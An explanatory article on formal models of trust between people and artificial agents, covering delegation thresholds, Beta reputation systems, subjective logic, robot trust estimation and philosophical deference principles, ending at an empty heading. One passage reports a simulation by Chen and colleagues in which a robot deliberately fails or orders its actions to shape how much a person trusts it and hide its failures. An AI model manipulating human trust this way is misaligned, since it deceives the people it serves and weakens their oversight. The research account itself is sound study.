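# Formal models of trust between humans and artificial agents, and how an agent's reliability can be verified

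## What does a formal model of trust describe?

Trust is the attitude of a party that depends on another for something it values and cannot be certain of getting. A formal model of trust describes that situation in mathematics or logic so that people can work out when the dependence makes sense. Economists and game theorists developed the main tradition of these models to describe dealings between people. From the 1990s, computer scientists adapted them to artificial agents, which are software that carries out tasks with some independence from the person who set them. Examples include a program that bids in an online market and a language model that writes and runs code.

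A formal model of trust lets one calculate what a person should do, given what she believes about the agent. The model can't show whether her belief is true. Somebody has to check that by testing the agent, watching it at work or proving something about it.

"She trusts him" usually leaves out what she trusts him to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that philosophers generally treat trust as a relation with three parts: the party that relies on another (the truster), the party relied on (the trustee), and what the trustee is trusted to do. A patient may trust her doctor to diagnose her but not to repair her car. In *Transitivity in Trust*, the cognitive scientists Falcone and Castelfranchi add a context and a goal. They write the relation as Trust(X, Y, C, τ, g), where X is the truster, Y is the trustee, C is the context, τ is the task, and g is the goal of X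 that the task would serve.

The truster has a goal, and her stake is what she loses if the trustee fails. She must also be unsure of the outcome. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021) count a user as trusting an AI system only if she sees failure as both undesirable and possible. A loan officer who relies on an automated credit score meets this condition, since the score may be wrong and the borrower may default. Someone who asks a system a question she already knows the answer to does not need to trust it.

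### The delegation threshold

Suppose a finished task is worth r = 10 to a person, in any unit she chooses. She can do it herself with effort e = 4, measured in the same unit, and always succeed. Or she can hand it to an agent that succeeds with probability p, at a cost of c = 1 for writing the instructions and paying the bill. If the agent fails, she gets nothing from the task and has no time to start again.

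Doing the task herself leaves her with r − e = 6. Delegating leaves her, on average, with pr − c = 10p − 1. She should delegate when

pr − c > r − e, which means p > 1 − (e − c)/r = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

This value is the delegation threshold. An agent that succeeds eight times in ten has an average return of 7, so it is worth using. One that succeeds six times in ten has an average return of 5, so she should do the work herself.

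The same threshold can be calculated from gains and losses. If the agent succeeds, she ends up with 9, 3 more than she would have had alone; if it fails, she ends up with −1, 7 less. The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, 7/(7 + 3). In 1958 the psychologist Morton Deutsch defined trust as applying only when the possible loss exceeds the possible gain, which here means a threshold above 0.5. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call this restriction arbitrary because even a small risk requires some trust, though a greater one requires more. The formula supports their view, since it works the same way below 0.5 as above it. If the person's own effort cost 8 instead of 4, for example, the threshold would be 0.3.

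Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that failure can do damage beyond the wasted investment, such as shame or a bad reputation. If this damage came to a further 10, the person would need p above 0.85. The formula compares averages, so it suits someone indifferent to risk. They also allow for personal caution, which would raise a nervous person's threshold above 0.7 even with the stakes unchanged.

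### Trust and mere reliance

So far the person has only been working out when to rely on the agent, but many philosophers think trust is more than reliance. Annette Baier drew this distinction in a 1986 essay. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates it with a neighbour who walks past a lecturer's door every day at five to noon, which the lecturer comes to use as a signal to leave for class. If the neighbour stays at home one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the neighbour had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could feel betrayed. For Baier, trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, and we can only rely on objects, not trust them.

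Most later philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. Candidates include the trustee's goodwill, a commitment the trustee has made, and the trustee's readiness to treat being counted on as a reason to act. Some theories, which the philosopher Karen Jones calls "risk-assessment views", leave the factor out. On these views, we trust whenever we think the risk of relying is low enough, and the trustee's motives matter only because they affect that risk. The delegation example is a simple risk-assessment view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard objection to such views is that they leave no way to distinguish trust from reliance.

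It is debatable how much this complaint matters for models of trust in software, since a program that fails has not obviously wronged its user. Jacovi and colleagues think AI systems have no intentions, but they keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to the systems. Nguyen keeps it because he holds that there is a second kind of trust, which is relying on a thing without thinking about whether it is reliable, and that we can trust a climbing rope or the ground in this way. A runner crossing a muddy field has to rely on the ground, but she does not trust it, so she tests each step.

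In the model, the counterpart to Nguyen's kind of trust is the burden of checking the agent's work. Suppose that inspecting the work lowers the person's payoff by k, that her inspection never errs, and that she now has time to redo bad work herself. Delegating with inspection then beats doing the task alone when p exceeds (1 + k)/4. If inspection is free, delegating is worthwhile even when the agent succeeds barely more than one time in four. At k = 1.8 the required p is back at 0.7, and above that k she always does better either to accept the work without inspection or to keep the task. At k = 3 even a flawless agent saves her nothing if she inspects its work. Much of the benefit of delegation therefore depends on her being able to stop checking.

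### Ability and willingness

Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual ability and willingness to do the task, whatever anyone believes about it. Trust is a property of the truster, and either can exist without the other.

The two components come from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory from the 1990s. Their *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems, 1998) describes trust as a bet and derives a "degree of trust" from its mental ingredients as a basis for deciding whether to delegate. The truster believes that the trustee can do the task, meaning that the trustee has the skill and know-how, and that the trustee will do it, meaning that the trustee is disposed to and will persist. The truster also has some belief about outside conditions that could help or hinder. Logicians have since turned these ingredients into axioms.

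Falcone and Castelfranchi leave open how the ingredients combine into a single degree of trust, requiring only that more confidence in an ingredient never reduces it. If the task needs both ability and willingness, and the two are independent, the natural choice is to multiply their probabilities. An agent that is able with probability 0.9 and willing with probability 0.8 then succeeds with probability 0.72, just above the 0.70 that the person in the example requires. If both probabilities are 0.8, the product is 0.64, and she should keep the task even though each probability alone exceeds 0.70. She should also keep it from the first agent if there is a 3 per cent chance of an outside obstacle, which lowers the probability of success to just under 0.70.

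A model of trust needs the ingredients as well as the probability p, because a number alone cannot explain why someone deciding whether to trust cares about some facts and ignores others, or guide them if the number is too low. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the decision needs only the probability, and that talk of trust in commerce adds nothing to talk of calculated risk. The sociologist Diego Gambetta had come close to inviting this argument by explaining trust as a probability of beneficial action high enough for us to consider cooperating. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that Williamson would be right to drop the word if trust were only a subjective probability. In reply, they give the example of an anxious father who wants to know whether his daughter is safe with the boy who accompanies her. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for a probability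 or the colour of the boy's car.

That last point also applies to machines. Suppose two agents each succeed 72 per cent of the time, but one fails because it sometimes lacks the skill and the other because it sometimes pursues a different goal. An easier task would help the first agent but do little for the second. Competence also carries over to a new truster more reliably than willingness does. If a friend vouches for a mechanic, the mechanic will be just as competent for a new customer, but his willingness may have depended on the friendship. So Williamson is right that only p matters at the moment of decision, but he is wrong about what goes into estimating p for a new task or a new truster.

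The richer theory is hard to run on a computer. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) contrast it with numerical models, which compute trust from past performance and reputation. Numerical models work well in structured settings but leave out goals and intentions. Programs that represent beliefs and goals symbolically tend to break down outside controlled conditions.

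Jacovi and colleagues say that software cannot be willing, and they treat willingness as part of capability because whatever the developer intended shows up in what the system can do. This loses nothing for a credit-scoring model. But an agent might be able to complete a task and instead use its abilities towards some other end, so a model of trust in such an agent needs willingness as a separate component. "Willing" can then mean that the agent applies its ability to the truster's task, which requires no claim about machine minds.

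### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues define trust in terms of a contract, meaning any stated behaviour that the user may expect of the system, such as accuracy, privacy, or equal treatment of two groups. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

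They insist that the contract be explicit, and one of their cases shows why. A classifier that is right half the time on a two-way choice can still be useful if its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern to the user. She can then tell which answers to accept, although the classifier is no more accurate than before. In the delegation example, suppose an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of one half of the tasks and 10 per cent of the other half. If the person cannot tell the halves apart, p is 0.5 and she should delegate nothing. If she can, she delegates the first half for an average of 8 per task and does the rest herself for 6, which averages 7 per task overall.

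Trust is warranted, on their account, when the trustee's actual trustworthiness causes it. The test is an intervention: change the system's ability to keep the contract and see whether the person's trust changes with it. Trust that comes from a polished interface fails, since the system could get worse behind the same screen and the user would feel as confident as ever. It fails even if the system happens to be excellent, in which case the trust is unwarranted and nothing ever goes wrong. (The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "warranted" more broadly, and would call trust in a trustworthy party well-grounded whatever produced it.)

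The loss from unwarranted trust is easy to compute. If the agent's true success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the person still believes it is 0.9 because the interface impresses her, she keeps delegating and averages 4 per task instead of the 6 she could have had.

Jacovi and colleagues turn the definition of warranted trust, as trust caused by trustworthiness, into an experiment. The experimenter measures trust, makes the system better or worse, and measures trust again. The size of the change indicates how far the trust was warranted. They regarded such methods as underdeveloped, and cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models. The test also doesn't check whether the level of trust is accurate, which is a separate requirement. Someone who always overestimates reliability by 0.2 would pass, because their trust rises and falls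 with the agent's trustworthiness, but they would also hand tasks to an agent with a true rate of 0.55, believing it to be 0.75.

### Belief and the choice to rely

If trust is a belief, it is strange to say "I decided to trust her." *On Trust*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that beliefs should come from prior expectations and evidence, and that if there seems to be room for a decision, something has gone wrong. Baier had similarly observed that most of us cannot accept the invitation "trust me" at will. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues that the benefits of trusting somebody are not evidence that the person is trustworthy.

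All of this is true of p, which the person in the example does not choose. She chooses whether to delegate, and that also depends on r, e and c. With p at 0.75, she delegates the ordinary task but keeps the one where failure would mean a further loss of 10, even though her view of the agent is the same in both cases. Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish the degree of trust, which is continuous, from the decision to delegate, which is yes or no. Several commenters on the LessWrong post drew the same distinction, describing trust as an action or as a willingness to be vulnerable.

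Relying on an agent sometimes changes how it behaves. For example, parents may lend a teenager the car in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager careful. A model can account for such changes by defining p as the probability of success given that the truster delegates the task.

Evidence changes p through Bayes' rule. The truster starts with a prior, her probability for a hypothesis before the evidence, and ends with a posterior, her probability after it:

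P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence).

The hypothesis is often about the agent's type, a fixed trait such as honesty or ability that the truster cannot observe directly. Suppose a good type succeeds with probability 0.9 and a bad type with probability 0.3, and the truster's prior for the good type is 0.5. The chance of success is then 0.6, so she does the work herself. After she sees the agent complete one comparable task, her posterior for the good type is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The chance of success on the next task is also 0.75, so she delegates.

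An agent with its own interests may choose its actions based on what the truster will do. Modelers then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. If the agent would gain by shirking once it had the task, and the person knows this, then it is an equilibrium for her to keep the task and for the agent to be ready to shirk, even when both would be better off if she delegated the task and the agent did it honestly.

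### Three families of model

Formal models differ mainly in where they get p. In probability models, the truster estimates it by counting the agent's past successes and failures. This assumes that she can tell a success from a failure and that the past tasks resemble the next one.

In models of deference, the agent forms its own judgement and the truster decides whether to adopt it. For example, if the agent reports that its plan will work with probability 0.8, the truster must decide whether to assign the same probability. These models assume that the agent reports its real opinion. Game theory deals with agents that exaggerate their confidence to get the job.

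In game models, the modeller specifies what each party wants and what each knows about the other, then derives p by working out whether the agent will do the task once entrusted with it. These models take the agent's aims as given, or at least a list of possible aims with a probability for each.

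## How can trust be calculated from past behaviour?

In the Beta model, the truster starts with a prior for p, the probability that an agent will complete a task. As outcomes accumulate, her estimate moves towards the share of past tasks that the agent completed. That share alone is a misleading estimate when the record is short, since an agent that has done a single task well has a perfect score.

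### Counting successes and failures

The truster doesn't know p, so she spreads her belief over all the values it could have between 0 and 1. In the Beta model this spread has the form

density of p ∝ p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1),

which is the Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean is a/(a + b). When a and b are both 1 the distribution is flat, so every value of p is equally plausible.

Suppose the agent then succeeds s times and fails f times. If every task has the same chance p of success, whatever happened on the others, the probability of that record is p^s × (1 − p)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity, and the exponents add up to give Beta(a + s, b + f). So the truster only has to add one to a for each success and one to b for each failure. Her degree of trust is the new mean,

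(a + s)/(a + b + s + f),

which is also her probability that the next task will succeed.

If the person in the delegation example has watched the agent complete 18 of 20 tasks, a flat prior gives her a posterior of Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 19/22, or about 0.86. This is above her threshold of 0.7, so she delegates the next task, for an average return of 7.6 instead of 6. She still sees about a 3 per cent chance that the agent's true success rate is below 0.7.

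A more sceptical person might start from Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.2. After the same 20 tasks, her estimate is only 20/30, or 0.67, so she does the work herself. After another 20 tasks with the same results, her estimate rises to 0.76 and she delegates too.

After two successes and no failures, the mean from a flat prior is 0.75, which is high enough to justify delegating even though there is a 34 per cent chance that the true rate is below 0.7. This uncertainty makes no difference for a single task, because the average return depends only on the mean, but it matters if more tasks will follow and she can learn about the agent only by using it. After one success the mean is 0.67, and delegating returns 0.33 less on average than doing the task herself. But there is a two-thirds chance that the agent succeeds again, which would raise the mean to 0.75, and delegating each later task would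 then return 0.5 more on average than doing it herself. The trial therefore breaks even on average if one more task follows and gives a net gain if there are several.

### Discounting old evidence

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) turns the Beta model into a rating system for online markets, where buyers deal with strangers. Because sellers change over time, the system multiplies the old counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time a new outcome arrives. The latest outcome then has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on.

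The order of the outcomes now matters. This is the person's degree of trust after 18 successes and 2 failures, from a flat prior:

| Forgetting factor | The 2 failures came first | The 2 failures came last |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (no forgetting) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| λ = 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

If the agent failed on the last two tasks and she sets λ at 0.8, she should take the work back.

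Forgetting helps her notice a change in the agent's behaviour. Jøsang and Ismail simulate a seller who gets 25 good ratings in a row and then 25 bad ones. If an agent behaved like this and she forgot nothing, her trust would fall below 0.7 only after 11 failures. At λ = 0.9, it would take 3. Forgetting also limits how high her trust can go. At λ = 0.9 the whole record counts for at most 10 tasks, so even an agent that never fails can't get above 0.92, and she could never give it a task with a threshold of 0.95.

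### Uncertainty and disbelief

An agent that nobody has tried and an agent that has succeeded 10 times in 20 both have a mean of 0.5 from a flat prior. Jøsang's subjective logic keeps them apart by replacing the single number with an "opinion" made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always sum to 1. The counts convert into an opinion as follows:

belief = s/(s + f + 2), disbelief = f/(s + f + 2), uncertainty = 2/(s + f + 2).

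The untried agent gets an uncertainty of 1, with belief and disbelief both at 0. The agent with 10 successes and 10 failures gets 0.45 for belief, 0.45 for disbelief and 0.09 for uncertainty. It might be sensible to try the untried agent on a low-stakes task, while there is little left to find out about the other. The agent with 18 successes and 2 failures gets 0.82 for belief, 0.09 for disbelief and 0.09 for uncertainty. Adding half its uncertainty to its belief gives back the Beta mean of 0.86.

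Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the number of outcomes, so it is the same for the agent that succeeds half the time and the one that nearly always succeeds. But the Beta distribution is wider for the agent that succeeds half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.10 compared with 0.07.

### Reports from other people

A truster with no experience of an agent can ask someone who has used it. If she fully trusts the adviser, she adds the adviser's counts to her own. If not, subjective logic has a rule for discounting the report. Let B₁, D₁ and U₁ be her belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the adviser's advice, and B₂, D₂ and U₂ the adviser's opinion of the agent. Her own opinion of the agent is then

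B = B₁B₂, D = B₁D₂, U = D₁ + U₁ + B₁U₂.

Suppose the adviser has given good advice 6 times out of 8, so her opinion of the adviser is 0.6 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. The adviser reports that the agent had 18 successes and 2 failures. Her opinion of the agent is then 0.49 belief, 0.055 disbelief and 0.455 uncertainty, with a mean of 0.72, which is just enough for her to delegate. The 20 reported outcomes count as much as 2.4 outcomes she observed herself. Her disbelief in the adviser becomes uncertainty about the agent, so she treats a liar's report as no information rather than as evidence that the opposite is true.

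A second adviser with the same standing and figures would raise the mean to 0.78. This result is correct only if the two advisers watched different tasks, because Jøsang and Ismail assume that reports are independent. Otherwise, the calculation would count the same experience twice.

Real ratings often break this assumption or are dishonest. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales, and the buyer became suspicious only just before paying. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite Resnick and colleagues' finding that eBay ratings were almost always positive, and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated. The correlation suggests that people return favours and retaliate.

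Jøsang and Ismail's system can give more weight to feedback on expensive transactions, which makes it harder to build a reputation on trivial sales. It has no defence against sellers who change their names. A seller with 2 successes and 18 failures has a mean of 0.14 but starts again at 0.5 under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail assume that some other mechanism verifies identities.

### Predicting how much a person trusts a machine

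The Beta model describes what a truster should believe. People who design robots also want to know what she actually believes, because someone who trusts a robot too little will take over work it could have done, and one who trusts it too much will not step in when it is about to fail. They model trust as a hidden variable, which a program estimates from the person's behaviour.

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek built one of these models, OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), for people who supervise a robot and can take over its controls. OPTIMo represents the supervisor's trust as a number between 0 and 1 (Xu, 2016, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*). Every few seconds it moves its estimate up or down according to how well the robot is performing and whether that performance has just changed. It then adjusts the estimate to fit what the supervisor did, making lower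 levels of trust more probable if she took the controls or pressed a "trust lost" button. OPTIMo learns separate weights for each person.

Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people, who each supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, coastlines and other boundaries. The program learned from the first five sessions and made predictions for the next five. For one participant, whose results Xu sets out in detail, the typical error in predicting reported trust was 0.09. The program was right 72 per cent of the time about whether this person would intervene and 70 per cent of the time about which of three trust buttons they would press.

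This participant's trust rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance and fell by 0.0118 when the robot first failed. Xu links this to the saying that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain. But a perfectly rational truster can show the same pattern. After 18 successes and 2 failures, one more success raises the Beta mean by 0.006, and one more failure lowers it by 0.038.

Reported trust varied greatly between participants and was only weakly related to how often the robot failed. The analysis may have understated this relationship because it also included how often people intervened, and people often intervene because the robot is failing. Still, all the participants supervised the same robot on the same routes, so unless they used the scale differently, some of them must have trusted it too much or too little.

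OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a chain of probability estimates in which each depends on the one before. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) instead estimates human trust with a Beta distribution. It argues that dynamic Bayesian networks do not describe mathematically how trust settles as a person keeps working with the same robot. In the Beta model, trust settles automatically because each success in an unbroken run raises the mean by less than the one before. The first raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, and the hundredth by about 0.0001.

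In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot uses its estimate of a person's trust to decide what to do next. The model, called a trust-POMDP, is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's trust θ, on a scale from 1 to 7. After each action, the expected new level is αθ + β, where α and β depend on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person stepped in. Chen and colleagues estimated these values from 222 people who watched videos of a robot clearing a table and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high.

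The table held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The team gained 3 points if the robot cleared the glass, lost 9 if the robot broke it, and scored 0 if the person picked it up herself. Her delegation threshold for the glass was therefore 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. For the can it was 0.67, and for a bottle it was 0, since the team lost no points if the robot dropped one.

A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Participants stepped in to take the glass less often with the trust-POMDP robot, by 31 per cent in an online test with 201 people and by 71 per cent in a laboratory test with 20 people. Its teams also scored significantly more points in both tests. The robot never failed in either test, so the team lost points every time a person stepped in.

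Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, think a single number for trust is too crude. In their theory the hidden variable is a set of models that the person thinks might describe the agent, with a probability for each. Her trust that the agent will meet a given standard is

P(standard met) = sum over the models M of P(standard met | M) × P(M).

The previous section's calculation with a good and a bad type of agent has this form. When the person sees the agent act, she updates P(M) by Bayes' rule. The models can differ in what the agent can do, how it does the task and whose goals it serves.

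Zahedi and colleagues tested the theory on 123 people, who filled in a trust questionnaire before and after watching a video of a robot. Good performance raised trust in every scenario. When the robot failed to lift a block, trust fell sharply. When it reached its goal in a roundabout way, trust rose, apparently because people cared more about its success than its method. In the third scenario, participants wanted the robot to help their friend win a competition. When it helped the friend's rival instead, trust fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

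People probably care more about whose side a robot is on than this result suggests. Only 18 people saw that video, and the questions meant to measure trust in the robot's purpose mostly asked whether it would complete its task. So the experiment supports the theory's account of ability better than its account of goals.

### Trust that the machine has not earned

These models predict how much a person will trust a machine, but they don't show that the trust is warranted. Zahedi and colleagues define trust as appropriate when the probability a person assigns to the agent meeting the standard equals the true probability. Watching the person can reveal only the probability she assigns, because the true probability depends on the agent.

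In the table-clearing experiments, the robot was equally skilled whichever object it picked up first, but the order affected how often people stepped in. This did no harm because the robot always succeeded. With a robot that handled bottles perfectly but broke the glass nine times in ten, the team would lose 7.8 points on average if the robot cleared the bottles first and the person then let it take the glass.

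Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that could break a glass when clearing a table, and they allowed it to fail on purpose. It began with the can, to find out how much the person trusted it. If she did not step in, it deliberately dropped the bottles so that she would take the glass herself. It did this because the researchers had told it how often it would break the glass and had rewarded it for the team's score. When they rewarded it for the person's trust instead, it went for the glass first, when she was most likely to step in and so would not see it fail. With that reward, the team averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 when the robot lowered her trust. The researchers did not test either strategy on people, and their model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them.

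### What the record must be like

Estimating p from past behaviour works only if the behaviour is stable. Forgetting old observations helps when behaviour changes gradually, but not with a seller who is honest until a sale is large enough to be worth cheating on. A software agent can also change suddenly if its developer replaces its program, and the old counts then describe a different agent.

The past tasks must also be comparable to the next one. Suppose 16 of the agent's 20 tasks were easy and it completed all of them, but it completed only 2 of the 4 hard ones. If the person calculates trust separately for each kind of task, starting from a flat prior, she gets 0.94 for easy tasks and 0.5 for hard ones, so she should delegate only the easy ones. With the pooled figure of 0.86, she would have delegated both. Narrower categories make the tasks more alike but leave fewer outcomes in each.

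A single count also mixes an agent's ability with its willingness. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would hand control to a simulated drone. Participants' overall trust correlated strongly with their estimates of both the drone's capability and its intentions.

Finally, the truster has to judge each outcome correctly. If 4 of the agent's 18 successes contained mistakes that she missed, its true record is 14 successes and 6 failures. The mean is then 0.68, so she should do the next task herself.

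## When should a person let another's judgement replace their own?

A track record gives one success rate for a whole class of tasks. An agent that examines a particular task may be able to estimate its chance of success more accurately, for example by detecting that the task is unusually hard. The person in the delegation example then has to choose between the agent's estimate and her own.

Philosophers treat this as a question about two probability functions. The truster's function, π, gives her probability for every proposition under consideration. The other function, P, belongs to the "expert", which can be anyone or anything she might defer to, such as a forecaster or a program. She knows π but not P, so she also has probabilities for what the expert's probabilities are. A principle of deference is a rule for how she should change her own probabilities when she learns about the expert's.

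### Reflection

The simplest principle is to copy the expert. If ρ is a particular set of probabilities, then

Reflection: π(· | P = ρ) = ρ.

When the truster learns the expert's probabilities, she adopts them. If the expert's probability of success is 0.8, hers becomes 0.8, and she delegates because that is above her threshold of 0.7.

Reflection fails when the expert is unsure of being the expert. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that you and Imani have the same evidence and that one of you, the expert, has judged it correctly. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think it equally likely to be either of you. You learn that the expert assigns a probability of 0.5 to Imani being the expert. Under Reflection, you should assign 0.5 too. But Imani assigns 1, so you must be the expert, and the right probability is 0.

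In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert with this kind of self-doubt "modest" and prove in general that Reflection rules such experts out. If ρ belongs to a modest expert, it assigns less than 1 to the proposition that P = ρ. Once the truster learns that P = ρ, she must assign this proposition 1, but Reflection also requires her to assign it the lower value that ρ assigns, which is a contradiction. Reflection would therefore stop her deferring to anyone who might have doubts about their own judgement, including many of the people most worth listening to.

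### New Reflection

In Dorst's example, you learn something that the expert did not know, which is who the expert is. Several philosophers therefore propose that the truster should adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning the same thing:

New Reflection: π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ).

This removes the contradiction, but it barely limits what opinions the expert can hold now. Dorst and colleagues show this with two possible states, a and b, which the truster thinks equally likely. Whichever state is true, the expert gives it a probability of only 0.2. The truster therefore knows that the expert always favours the false state.

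She still satisfies New Reflection. If she learns that the expert assigns probability 0.2 to *a*, she can infer that *a* is true. The expert would infer the same on learning that these are the expert's probabilities. Both end up certain of *a*, so they agree, as New Reflection requires.

But she would be foolish to let this expert bet for her. Suppose she must bet on a or b, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. By her own probabilities, either bet has an expected value of 0. The expert would bet on b when a is true and on a when b is true, so it would lose 1 every time. Under New Reflection, she can still count as deferring to this anti-expert.

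### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues instead define deference in terms of decisions. The truster defers to an expert if, for every possible decision, she would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with her own. They call this condition Value and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. The expert must choose according to the truster's payoffs, and the truster must hand over the decision before learning what the expert thinks.

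It is hard to check every possible decision, so they look for an equivalent condition on opinions:

Total Trust: E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

Here E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, and E_π is the truster's. The expert's estimate is the average of X's possible values, weighted by the expert's probabilities. If the truster learns that this estimate is at least t, her own must be at least t. The same holds for "at most". A proposition counts as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so Total Trust covers probabilities too.

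Total Trust allows for modesty because it uses "at least t" instead of "exactly t". Suppose a different expert assigns probability 0.9 to a when a is true, and 0.8 to b when b is true. If the truster learns that this expert assigns 0.9 to a, she becomes certain of a. Her probability of 1 differs from the expert's but meets the requirement of at least 0.9. The anti-expert fails the test because when the truster learns that it assigns at least 0.8 to a, she becomes certain that a is false.

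Dorst and colleagues also work out which modest experts can pass. Each set of opinions the expert might have must be a weighted average of the other possible sets and what the expert would think if told that this set was the expert's. The truster's opinions must be an average of all the possible sets. The expert who assigns 0.9 to a in state a and 0.2 in state b passes, because 0.9 lies between 0.2 and 1, the value the expert would assign if told which opinions were the expert's. The anti-expert fails because its 0.2 does not lie between 0.8 and 1.

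### Why trust and good decisions go together

The main theorem in *Deference Done Better* is that Total Trust and Value are equivalent when the number of possible states is finite. The delegation example shows why the person needs Total Trust. Suppose the person lets the agent estimate its chance of success on each task, take the task if the estimate is above 0.7, and otherwise hand it back. On half of the tasks, the agent estimates 0.75, so it takes them, but it succeeds only 65 per cent of the time. On the other half, it estimates 0.1 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

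For each task the agent takes, it estimates her payoff at 6.5 but she estimates it at 5.5, so Total Trust fails. If the agent decides, she expects 5.5 on half of the tasks and 6 on the rest, an average of 5.75, whereas keeping them all would give her 6. The general proof has the same form. If her estimate of some quantity stays below t when she learns that the expert's is at least t, then the expert would turn down a sure sum between the two estimates for something she considers worth less.

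The other half of the proof shows that Total Trust is enough. Suppose it holds but, for some decision, she would do better to choose an option herself. Define an option's margin as the amount by which it beats whatever the expert will choose. She expects her option to have a positive margin, so under Total Trust the expert must expect one too in at least one possible state. This can happen because a modest expert is unsure what it will choose. Let m be the largest margin that the expert might expect for any option. The expert would expect m only for the option it chooses. So if she learns that the expert expects a margin of m for an option, she knows that the expert will choose that option and that its actual margin is 0. Her estimate is then 0 and the expert's is m, which contradicts Total Trust.

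The principle has to cover all quantities, because a version limited to propositions would not rule out some bad decisions. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possible states, in which a bet pays 29, −3 or −13. The truster's probabilities for these states are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so to her the bet is worth −0.26. The expert has one of three sets of probabilities, under which the bet is worth 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6. All three values are positive, so she knows in advance that the expert will take a bet she thinks is bad. Yet she defers to the expert on every proposition, even conditional on other propositions.

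Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Greater accuracy on one popular measure, average squared error, is not enough. The agent that estimates 0.75 and 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.16, while the person, who can only assign every task the overall success rate of 0.375, has an error of 0.23. She still loses by letting the agent decide, because its estimate of 0.75 is overconfident and falls just above her threshold.

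### Trust within a domain

Few experts deserve deference on everything. A weather forecaster is worth following on rain but not on share prices, so a truster can apply Total Trust only to quantities that depend on the weather. *Local Trust*, a forum post based on *Deference Done Better*, describes a forecaster with this record:

| Forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
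|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Someone who knows this record but not today's forecast gives rain a probability of 0.4. If he learns that the forecast is at least 75 per cent, he raises this to exactly 0.75. For every other threshold too, learning that the forecast is at least that high makes his probability at least that high, so he totally trusts the forecaster about rain. But if he learns that the forecast is exactly 75 per cent, his probability becomes 0.70, so he does not satisfy Reflection. This can happen even if the forecaster is not modest, meaning that she has no doubts about her own expertise.

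Suppose that he assigns a loss of 3 to carrying an umbrella and 10 to getting wet, so he should carry it when the probability of rain is above 0.3. His own estimate is always 0.4, so left to himself he carries it every day, for an average loss of 3. If the forecaster decides for him, he carries it only on the 40 per cent of days when she forecasts at least a 75 per cent chance of rain, for an average loss of 1.2. On another 10 per cent of days it rains after a lower forecast and he gets wet, which adds 1. The total is 2.2, so he should let her decide.

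He can sometimes do better still by hearing the forecast and then deciding for himself. If his only umbrella is so bulky that carrying it means a loss of 7.2, he should carry it only when the probability of rain is above 72 per cent. Without the forecast, he leaves it at home and loses 4 on average. If he follows the forecaster, he carries it when the forecast is 75 per cent, and his average loss is 3.88. If he instead corrects the 75 per cent forecast to 70 per cent, he carries it only when rain is certain, and his average loss falls to 3.81.

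Local trust guarantees that a person betting on a single yes-or-no question does at least as well by letting the expert decide as by relying on their own prior opinion. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that this also holds for questions with more possible answers, but do not prove it.

### An agent with different values

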